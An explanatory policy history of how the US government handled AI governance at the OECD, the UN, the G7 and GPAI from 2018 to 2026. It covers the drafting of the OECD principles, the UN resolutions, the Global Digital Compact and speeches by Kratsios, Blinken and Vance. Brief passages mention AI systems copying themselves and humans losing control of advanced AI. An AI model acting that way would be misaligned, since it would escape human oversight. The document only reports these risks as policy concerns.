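# The United States Government on AI Governance at the OECD and the United Nations, 2018 to 2026

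## The OECD, the UN and the American part in writing the OECD AI Principles (2018 to 2020)

No international body regulates artificial intelligence (AI). Governments discuss it in many forums, and most of their agreements are non-binding. The two forums that have mattered most to the United States are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, and the United Nations (UN), where every state, including China, has a seat. Since 2018, the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration have each had to decide which AI issues to take to the OECD, which to take to the UN and which to keep out of both.

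From 2018 to 2020, the United States broadly favoured the OECD over the UN for work on AI. US officials helped to write the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and one of them called the OECD "our preferred venue". But for more than a year they also resisted a plan by Canada and France for a new AI body outside the UN, so dislike of the UN cannot fully explain US policy in this period.

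### How the two bodies differ

The OECD had 36 members when it took up AI and has 38 now. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes a Council made up of ambassadors from the member states and the European Commission, with committees of national officials below it. The Council acts by mutual agreement, so one government can block a text. If a government abstains instead, the text goes ahead for everyone else.

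A Council Decision binds every member that did not abstain, while a Recommendation is not binding but carries an expectation that members will follow it. In the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD explains that practice gives such texts "great moral force" and that members who do not intend to follow one usually abstain.

The UN has 193 member states, all of which have a seat in the General Assembly, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes of the Assembly's 2026 meeting on AI. Each state has one vote there. A majority carries most resolutions, and two thirds the weightier ones, though many pass without a vote. What the Assembly resolves about the conduct of states is also only a recommendation. (The Security Council can bind states, and there the United States and China each hold a veto, but the UN's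 AI work has run mainly through the Assembly and specialised agencies.)

On paper, an OECD Recommendation and a UN General Assembly resolution have about the same legal force, which is almost none. The difference that matters to a large power such as the United States is that it can block an OECD Recommendation, while an Assembly resolution can pass even if it votes no.

Industry also has a different role in each organization. The OECD has four standing stakeholder groups, for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's science and technology work when it wrote the AI Principles, explains in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) that stakeholders have had a formal role since 2008. They can take part in meetings, see most documents and argue with governments directly. Companies have no seat in the UN General Assembly,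 but they can join one UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and propose technical standards there. This became an American complaint once Chinese companies did so.

The AI Principles were worth fighting over, though they bind nobody, partly because non-binding texts tend to lead to binding law. The European Union drew on the OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines of 1980 for its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019). An OECD official told the same outlet that the United States signed up to the AI Principles because it wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology, and worried that since the GDPR the Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters.

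### From expert group to Recommendation

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where officials from member governments meet, agreed to set up an expert group to scope out principles for AI. The group met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. The OECD's list of participants has 55 full members. Most came from governments, and the rest from companies, unions, universities and campaign groups. Two Russians and experts from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part, although none of those countries belongs to the OECD. Nobody represented China. The members also included an official of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which the United States left at the end of 2018.

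The committee of government officials negotiated the final text from a draft that, in the OECD's word, the experts' work had "informed". The committee approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted it in Paris on 22 May. All 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for a total of 42 countries.

The Recommendation has two halves. One sets out principles for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people that develop, deploy or operate AI:

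1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination, social justice and labour rights, and should build in safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
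3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should be able to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase of a system's life.
5. Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their role.

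The other half asks governments to do five things:

1. Invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment in it.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including ways to share data safely.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps AI move from research to deployment, with room for experiments, and review regulation so that it encourages innovation and competition.
4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with a fair transition for workers.
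5. Co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and on ways to measure AI.

The Recommendation does not ban anything or single out any technology. Its only enforcement mechanism was a requirement that the committee report within five years on how countries were carrying it out. The Council has since revised the text twice, in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system and in May 2024 to address issues such as misinformation and systems that need to be overridden or shut down. The current OECD version keeps the same ten headings in somewhat longer form.

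### Did the United States draft it?

American officials have described their part in three ways. Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, said in Paris in May 2019 that the United States had worked with partners to "draft the principles". By February 2020 the White House was making the larger claim that it had "led the development of the first-ever international AI principles", in a release preserved in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020). On another White House page, the same administration wrote only that the United States "joined with other OECD countries" to advance them.

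The expert group's record supports the modest accounts of the American role. Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister for science, chaired the group and then the committee that negotiated the text. Korean press coverage, such as The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium*, credits Min with leading the adoption. Three of the group's 55 members represented the US government, the same number as Korea had. The US government's representatives were Adam Murray of the State Department; Fiona Alexander of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that handles internet policy; and Jim Kurose of the National Science Foundation, who was also assistant director for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

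Kurose's contribution is the most visible. With Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA, Kurose moderated the subgroup on the "AI system lifecycle", which runs from design and data through testing to deployment and monitoring. The final Recommendation defines that term and bases much of its safety principle on it. A Mexican regulator and a Slovenian researcher moderated the other subgroup, on what counts as AI.

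The American part in writing the principles was larger if companies, universities and campaigners are counted along with the government. Microsoft's Carolyn Nguyen sat on the OECD's expert group for its business committee, known as BIAC, with a colleague from IBM's Irish arm. OpenAI, Harvard and MIT supplied invited experts. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), BIAC's American affiliate, was pleased with the outcome. USCIB (2019) reported that its members had "contributed directly" to all ten points, and stressed that the principles were "not prescriptive". Marc Rotenberg, who headed the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), was a member of the expert group through the civil society group. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* reports that he praised the administration for backing the OECD process and also wanted governments to set "red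 lines" for some uses of AI. The Recommendation has no red lines, which is what the companies preferred.

The bargaining among governments is harder to trace, but people on both sides described real concessions. Ten days after the committee approved the draft, David Redl, the head of NTIA, told a business audience that it had been "a hard fought negotiation for the United States", with plenty of give and take, in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Redl at Going Digital* (2019). Anne Carblanc, who ran the OECD's digital policy division, told the National Observer that the Americans had been "making compromises" throughout. Neither identified the clauses involved.

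The wording hints at who influenced which provisions. Those on labour rights, social justice, inequality and a fair transition for workers do not read like the first choice of an administration that was cutting regulation at home. Participants told Science|Business for *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019) that European Commission reports had fed into the work and that Brussels terms such as "inclusiveness" kept appearing. The provisions on experimentation, competition and "economic incentives to innovate" are closer to American policy. On accountability, the negotiators seem to have settled for a word that each side could interpret in its own way. Some participants thought it could apply to companies that release faulty AI code, while others replied that the drafters would have written "liable" if they had meant that.

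According to OECD officials, the United States was among the countries keen for the document to reinforce democratic values centred on human rights, a request that fits the stereotype less well.

The United States was one of several drafters, and an influential one. It had officials at every stage, an effective veto at the end and friendly companies in the expert group. Saying it led the process would overstate its role, because a Korean was the chair and the Americans, by their own account, had to make concessions.

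### What Kratsios said in Paris

Kratsios gave the fullest American explanation of why the text was worth signing in a speech at the OECD on 21 May 2019, the day before adoption. (The White House's list of speeches dates it to the 22nd. LittleSis, a public database on influential people, has a full copy.) The speech is worth reading closely because Kratsios has remained central to US policy on AI governance. He became US chief technology officer later in 2019, and in 2025, as director of OSTP, he went to the UN to reject its governance of AI.

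Kratsios's main reason for supporting the Recommendation was that "America and like-minded democracies of the world" would commit to common AI principles for the first time. Another was that, as he described it, the Recommendation called for "flexible, light touch policy environments", which matched the White House view that research should come before any proposal to regulate. He warned that rushing into "onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand the lead to authoritarian governments. He also pointed to the overlap with the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched by executive order that February. He praised the OECD, though he said it works best when it uses its capacity for fact-finding and analysis and brings different stakeholders together.

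Kratsios's speech described the Recommendation selectively. The text contains neither the phrase "light touch" nor the "free, fair, and reciprocal markets" that he listed among the democratic principles it reaffirmed. It does mention labour rights, social justice, inequality and the environment, which the speech left out. Such selectiveness is not unusual when a minister or an official promotes an agreement at home, but it meant that the United States and, say, France could sign the same text in 2019 and still disagree about what it called for. Kratsios came close to acknowledging this when he said it was "no surprise" that OECD countries would differ in their approach to technology policy.

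NTIA made a similar case in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*. Alexander (2019) wrote that many groups were working on AI, but that the OECD was unique because its members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation. That made it a place where the United States could "promote a pro-innovation agenda while tackling tough policy issues".

Redl's March speech bears most directly on the choice between the OECD and the UN. He said NTIA was refocusing on the OECD and on APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, because American companies had told it that some international organisations were better than others at productive discussion. He argued that the United States should worry far more about how China and Russia handle data than about any disagreement with Europe or Japan over privacy law. He also said it would refuse any plan to put international organisations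 in charge of important decisions about the internet, since that could leave the internet to "a bureaucracy which does not recognize consensus".

This preference for the OECD had as much to do with decision rules as with values. The United States still sought influence within the UN in 2018. In the same speech, Redl took credit for getting Doreen Bogdan-Martin, a former NTIA official, elected to a top post at the ITU, and for working with allies to stop that agency from widening its mandate.

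### The G20 takes up the text, and an American chairs the follow-up

In June 2019, weeks after the OECD adopted its principles, ministers of the G20, the group of large economies that includes China and Russia, issued "G20 AI Principles". These drew heavily on the OECD's, according to *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the American tech-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project. G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit at the end of the month.

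An early draft described the G20 statement as "based on" the OECD's work, but the final version used "drawn from". According to Science|Business, the negotiators softened the phrase for countries such as China and Russia, which did not want to seem to endorse a statement from an organization they had not joined.

Japan did most of the work behind this outcome. It chaired the G20 that year, and its senior officials travelled widely to line up support. The outcome also fits an American strategy of settling the text among allies and then letting other countries sign, but the democracies were not united. Participants described the United States and China as an "odd couple" in these meetings, since both argued for economic growth and national autonomy, while the EU and Canada pressed for international co-ordination on privacy and social protection.

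The United States wanted the follow-up work to stay at the OECD. A State Department official told Science|Business in July 2019 that the OECD was the "preferred venue" because it was an economic organisation and not a security one. The official said of an AI treaty, "We don't see any need for that."

The follow-up to the principles suited Washington well, and American influence is easier to see in it than in the drafting in 2019. In February 2020 the OECD opened an online observatory of national AI policies and convened an advisory network of more than 70 experts, called ONE AI, to turn the principles into practical guidance. Its first chair was Adam Murray of the State Department. Murray explains in *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* that the network reported to the same committee of government officials that had negotiated the Recommendation. People from American institutions helped to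 run all three of its initial working groups: OpenAI and Georgetown University on classifying AI systems, Murray with Microsoft and IBM on applying the five principles, and Stanford University on national policies.

### From holdout to founding member of GPAI

In December 2018, while the OECD was still drafting its principles, Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modeled on the UN's climate science panel. They hoped to set it up through the G7 group of wealthy democracies, and later renamed it the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that by January 2020 every G7 member except the United States backed it.

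Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, gave WIRED two reasons for rejecting the group, which was made up of America's closest allies. She said it "could be too heavy-handed" and would duplicate what the OECD was already doing with principles that she considered not too restrictive.

On 28 May 2020, while the United States chaired the G7, Kratsios announced that the country would join GPAI after all, partly because GPAI had changed. He told the Associated Press that American negotiators had worked to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body" (*US Joins International AI Panel*, Manufacturing Business Technology). Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reports that members would follow the OECD AI Principles, and that this addressed an earlier American worry that the two frameworks might conflict. Wyckoff adds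 that the United States supported housing GPAI at the OECD.

The other reason was China. Kratsios accused Beijing of "twisting technology" against civil liberties and complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the UN. He compared the partnership, in comments to Bloomberg, with American efforts to keep Chinese suppliers out of 5G networks. He told Fox News that China would "not be able to join" because it did not meet the standards of the principles (*US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*). Less than a year earlier, China had joined the other G20 leaders in welcoming principles drawn from the same OECD text.

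Kratsios already knew the China argument before May 2020. France's digital minister, Cédric O, had raised the partnership with him in Washington in December 2019, and told WIRED afterwards that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want the Chinese model of AI. I think the Americans accepted that argument once the common rules were the OECD's and the new body could not make its own. Kratsios's account supports this reading, because it places the negotiations over those concessions before the decision to join.

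In July 2024 the OECD's secretary-general announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's AI work. Brookings counted 44 countries in the combined body.

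## The Biden administration works through the G7, the OECD and the UN (2021 to 2024)

The Biden administration kept the detailed work on AI among allies, as its predecessor had, but it also led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly. In the G7 and the OECD, it sought commitments from the companies that build the most advanced systems. At the UN, it wanted every government, including China's, to accept the general ideas behind those commitments, and it sought goodwill among developing countries. In October 2024, it told the General Assembly that it did not want a UN office for AI.

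### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a summit in Hiroshima chaired by Japan. They asked their ministers to work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) with help from the OECD and GPAI. The OECD surveyed G7 governments on the risks and opportunities they saw. On 30 October 2023 the leaders welcomed International Guiding Principles and a voluntary Code of Conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI. The two texts contain the same eleven points, and the code adds detail on how to carry them out.

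Much of the G7 code's content came from Washington. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on matters such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. A US official quoted in Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) traced the code to those pledges. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, later gave the same account but credited Japan with leading the work. Both were describing their own administration's achievement, but the pledges and the code overlap enough to make the account credible.

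The code asks companies to:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment, with internal and independent external testing.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses they suit.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
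6. Invest in security, including physical security and protection against insiders.
7. Use watermarks or similar tools, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Put a priority on research into safety and harm to society.
9. Put a priority on systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change and health.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
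11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

The code is much more specific about dangers than the OECD AI Principles. Under its first point, companies should consider whether a system could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, aid hacking, copy itself or train other models. But the code has no regulator or penalties, and each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way. This suited both the US government, which had no general AI statute, and the European Union, which was then finishing a binding one.

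The G7 gave the monitoring to the OECD, which wrote a questionnaire for companies on how they assess risk, secure their systems, handle incidents and label content. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it in the summer of 2024. The OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Biden left office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them, so readers can compare what companies report but cannot tell from the answers alone whether a company does what it reports.

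### Leaving and rejoining UNESCO

The administration's clearest move back towards the UN on technology was to rejoin UNESCO. The first Trump administration had announced in October 2017 that the United States would leave the agency, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the departure took effect at the end of 2018. The State Department cited mounting unpaid dues, the need for fundamental reform and what it called continuing anti-Israel bias. The dues had mounted because US law bars funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, as UNESCO did in 2011.

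The United States was still outside UNESCO in November 2021, Biden's first year, so it took no part when member states, including China, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The text is non-binding and, unlike the OECD's AI recommendation, rejects specific uses of AI, namely social scoring and mass surveillance.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, after Congress had allowed funding to resume. Biden's officials argued for returning mainly as a way to compete with China, which they believed was using the American absence to shape rules on AI and technology education.

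In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again, effective 31 December 2026. The State Department accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it again objected to Palestine's membership. So AI was an important reason for the return but not for either departure, and the departures are weak evidence of what Washington thought of UNESCO's work on AI.

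### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

In his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, Biden told the government to lead efforts towards a strong international framework. Within weeks American diplomats began negotiating a General Assembly resolution. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the United States went to the Assembly "to have a truly global conversation" about AI.

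Sullivan said the talks took nearly four months. Another official, quoted by the Associated Press in Medicine Hat News, said they took about three months and included 42 hours of group negotiation, hundreds of hours of talks with individual countries and suggestions from 120 nations. *United Nations adopts US-led resolution to safely develop AI* quotes an official who told reporters there were "lots of heated conversations" with Russia, China and other adversaries.

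The United States tabled the draft on 11 March 2024 with 54 other sponsors, including most of its allies as well as Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. India added its name within days, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024). The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March, by which time it had 123 co-sponsors, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2024). They included China, which had joined at the last minute. No state insisted on a vote, but the 193 members did not necessarily all agree with every clause.

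The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is largely about development. It calls on states to help poorer countries with infrastructure, skills, funding and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", wording that protects companies from having to hand over their technology. It encourages governments to adopt their own rules for AI, have systems tested for risks before use, protect privacy and study the effects on jobs. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that "are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". That clause is closer to a ban than anything in the OECD AI Principles, although each state decides which of its own systems it covers.

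The resolution does not cover military AI. Roll Call reported that the administration left it out on purpose and pursued a separate declaration on military uses with governments that chose to sign. The resolution also creates no rules, treaty process or form of international governance, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The resolution sets no deadlines, commits no money and does not mention biological weapons or self-copying models, which the G7 code had listed as dangers five months earlier.

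Much of the rest of the code is there. The resolution encourages states to promote:

| G7 Code of Conduct, October 2023 | UN resolution, March 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Identify and reduce risks before and during deployment | Identify, test and reduce vulnerabilities and risks before deployment |
| Find and report vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Feedback mechanisms for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities and misuse |
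| Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Develop, apply and disclose ways of monitoring and managing risk |
| Invest in security, including physical security | Invest in safeguards, including physical security |
| Content authentication and provenance tools such as watermarking, where feasible | Content authentication and provenance tools such as watermarking or labelling, where feasible |

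The resolution's wording is also similar to the G7's, particularly on watermarking, but it never names the G7 or the OECD. Instead, it takes note of work by UN bodies, including the UNESCO recommendation adopted in the United States' absence. Omitting the G7's name probably made its ideas easier for China, Russia and Cuba to accept, as omitting the OECD's name had at the G20 in 2019.

### China's resolution of July 2024

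China followed with its own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July. It focuses on helping developing countries build and use AI through training, joint laboratories, finance and technology transfer, and requests that the secretary-general report on the difficulties they face. It also excludes military uses, uses the American resolution's description of trustworthy AI, and reaffirms that resolution by name.

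China and 27 other countries, including Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Venezuela, sponsored the UN General Assembly draft of 25 June. Of these 28, only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia had also been on the first list of sponsors for the American text. The United States was not an original sponsor of China's draft but had become a co-sponsor by the time of adoption, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). China, likewise, was not an original sponsor of the American resolution but had become a co-sponsor by the time it was adopted.

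ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role" but also criticized it. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu argued that such measures conflicted with the resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The American resolution contains the same phrase, in a paragraph on cooperation with the private sector. Both governments could support this wording because neither resolution obliged them to change their trade or investment policy.

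Fu also told reporters that China wanted to highlight the central role of the UN in AI governance. The resolution is narrower, supporting a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which the United States could accept without conceding anything about who should govern AI.

### The Global Digital Compact

The question of who should govern AI came up directly in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted in September 2024. In an early submission, the United States asked for a modest document that would set out shared principles, leave some topics to expert forums and avoid duplicating existing work. It preferred to hold the follow-up discussion in the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting where companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments. The submission did not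 propose a scientific panel or an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Its section on AI offered the UN existing American and OECD ideas. It recommended the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It also called for a policy environment with a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" that preserves "economic incentives to innovate". Both phrases come, in the same order, from the preamble to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation.

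By the spring of 2024, UN officials and their advisers had larger plans. A draft of the Compact dated 1 April recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting AI governance". Before talks resumed in May, the US government issued a paper responding to the recommendations of the secretary-general's advisory body on AI. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* presented this as a rebuff. The final Compact gives the UN "an important role" instead of a central one, as the United States and others had wanted.

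According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Compact committed states to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which the advisory body had recommended. The dialogue was to take place alongside existing UN meetings. The Compact did not adopt the advisory body's proposal for a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

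The United States joined the consensus on the Compact, but its delegate set out the limits of that support in a speech on 7 October 2024 (UN General Assembly, 2024). He cautioned "against duplication" on AI and said that nothing in the Compact required a new UN office for AI, which the United States "does not support". He also denied that international law required the Compact's measures on data, and referred to a longer list of written clarifications. He neither praised nor opposed the panel and the dialogue in the speech.

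These were clarifications to an agreement that Washington said it was "proud to have supported". Russia and Argentina went further and dissociated themselves from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN avoids surrendering the internet to Russia and China for now*. During the talks, the United States and the EU had also resisted a Russian and Chinese push for "Internet sovereignty", meaning full state control over national networks. American caution about the UN therefore reflected partly concerns about AI institutions and partly an older dispute about the internet, which Redl had raised in 2019.

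### Blinken at the Security Council

The administration made its strongest case for the UN in its last weeks. The United States held the presidency of the Security Council in December 2024, and Blinken chaired a meeting on AI on the 19th. According to the UN transcript, he warned of more destructive cyberattacks, of repressive governments using AI to track journalists and dissidents, and of faulty algorithms in weapons that could start a conflict by accident. He argued that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to adapt to AI. He said its members should help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

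Blinken's use of "enforce" was remarkable for an American secretary of state speaking about AI at the UN, and it went further than any General Assembly resolution on AI had. But the United States has a veto in the Security Council, so he was offering a larger role to a body that could not act against American wishes. He did not propose a resolution or a new institution. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had opened the meeting by urging states to set up the scientific panel and the dialogue quickly. Blinken praised the Compact's vision but did not mention the panel or the dialogue.

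He also described how the administration believed its diplomacy fitted together. American companies had made pledges, the G7 had expanded them into a code, and the General Assembly had then adopted the first resolution on AI. "The US and our partners have developed a global consensus for AI," he said, "and now we're building upon it." He then listed a network of government AI safety institutes, a declaration on military AI backed by nearly 60 governments, and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Signing the convention in 2024 was a change for the United States, because a State Department official had seen no need for an AI treaty in 2019. The Council of Europe is a European human rights organisation, separate from both the OECD and the UN.

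### Support for the UN, or a way to spread allied norms?

Blinken's sequence is good evidence that the administration used the UN to spread norms that allies had already settled. Roll Call likewise described the March resolution as based on the company pledges, and the wording of the resolution and of the American submission on the Compact points the same way. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, give a reason why this order made sense. They argue that like-minded allies can co-operate most deeply on AI, while wider groups have less common ground. (One of the authors is Wyckoff, the former OECD official, and all of them favour many overlapping forums over a single global one.)

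A desire for endorsements alone does not explain why the administration rejoined UNESCO and resumed funding it, co-sponsored China's resolution, and accepted a panel and a dialogue that it had not asked for. Developing countries also changed what the United States proposed at the UN. The G7 code has one point about the world's greatest challenges, whereas the March resolution puts development first and gives it more space than safety testing.

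The administration supported the UN's work on AI, but only for particular purposes. It valued the General Assembly as a place to agree on broad principles and help poorer countries gain access to AI, and the Security Council as a place to discuss threats to peace. It kept the monitoring of American companies at the OECD, where China had no seat. Competition with China was also a reason to take part at the UN, where the administration did not want to leave China unopposed.

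The Compact left the General Assembly to negotiate the new panel's size, membership and powers, and the format of the dialogue. Serious talks began in 2025, after Biden's diplomats had left.

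## The second Trump administration rejects UN governance of AI (2025 to 2026)

The second Trump administration let the UN set up its AI panel and dialogue in August 2025, then voted against the panel's members six months later. It still sent an official to the dialogue's first full session in July 2026. Over the same period, its officials went from warning against too much regulation to rejecting "global governance of AI" altogether. Their actions were less consistent than their speeches, since they refused some non-binding texts on AI and accepted others.

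### The Paris refusal

At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the inauguration, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He mainly criticized Europe, complaining that EU rules on online platforms and data protection burdened American companies, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on them. He also warned countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said would use it to get inside their information infrastructure.

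The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, a non-binding call for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed, including China, France and India. Britain also declined, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The US government gave no comparable explanation, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons.

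In the speech, Vance asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. CSIS notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

### What the General Assembly created in August 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of talks on the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue, the two bodies that states had promised in the Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote.

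Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write one summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter briefs on particular themes. They have no power to set standards or inspect companies.

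The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe AI systems, skills and computing power in developing countries, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies.

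The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. An agreed text would carry more weight than a co-chairs' summary, though it would still not be regulation.

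The United States recorded a reservation. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, its delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the text to consensus. She described the panel as a "non-binding international independent scientific process" and called the common understandings unnecessary and at odds with "open and frank discussions". She also dissociated the United States from the resolution's references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, which she called "soft global governance". Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution.

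The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, omits the American statement. It does report that on the same morning the United States forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. American diplomats were therefore willing to vote alone that day but chose not to do so over AI, probably because they thought the resolution tolerable with a reservation attached.

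### Trump and Kratsios at the UN in September 2025

Four weeks later, on 23 September, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. He proposed an AI verification system that every country could trust. "Hopefully, the U.N. can play a constructive role," he said, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He added that AI could do tremendous good but "also can be dangerous".

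The next day, OSTP director Michael Kratsios told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Nine months earlier, Antony Blinken had urged the Council to help set and eventually enforce norms on AI. Kratsios's short speech, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), gave several reasons for this position.

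He began by arguing that a good future with AI depended on free citizens, prudent leaders who work together and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". This left room for governments to cooperate, but not for a body above them. Even when he accepted that military and intelligence uses of AI needed high standards of privacy and civil liberties, he cited the standards in American law and did not mention international law.

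He contrasted this with "bureaucratic management". He said that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He offered no example, but by the last claim he seems to have meant that rules concentrate control of a technology in fewer hands, possibly the wrong ones.

Kratsios also dismissed the concerns that lead other governments to want rules. He called "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that were dangers to progress. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had just told the Council that researchers do not know how to make advanced AI reliably follow instructions, and that humans could lose control of it. Kratsios did not respond to that claim. Bengio's briefing also included biological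 weapons, a danger Trump had raised a day earlier, which makes Trump's concern hard to separate from the risks Kratsios dismissed.

He warned that improper use of AI by authoritarian governments could "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". He did not name China or say that it controlled the UN's work. The administration made that charge in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where, according to CSIS, it complained of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over international governance efforts.

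He proposed American exports in place of UN governance. The United States would use "dealmaking and diplomacy" to help allies and trading partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" from secure American technology.

CSIS considers the September speech a sharper break than the Paris refusal, but most of it was already in the August reservation. The American delegate had rejected attempts by global bodies to assert "undue influence" over AI governance and had warned about overregulation in nearly the same words. The September speech came from a more prominent speaker and added the word "totally".

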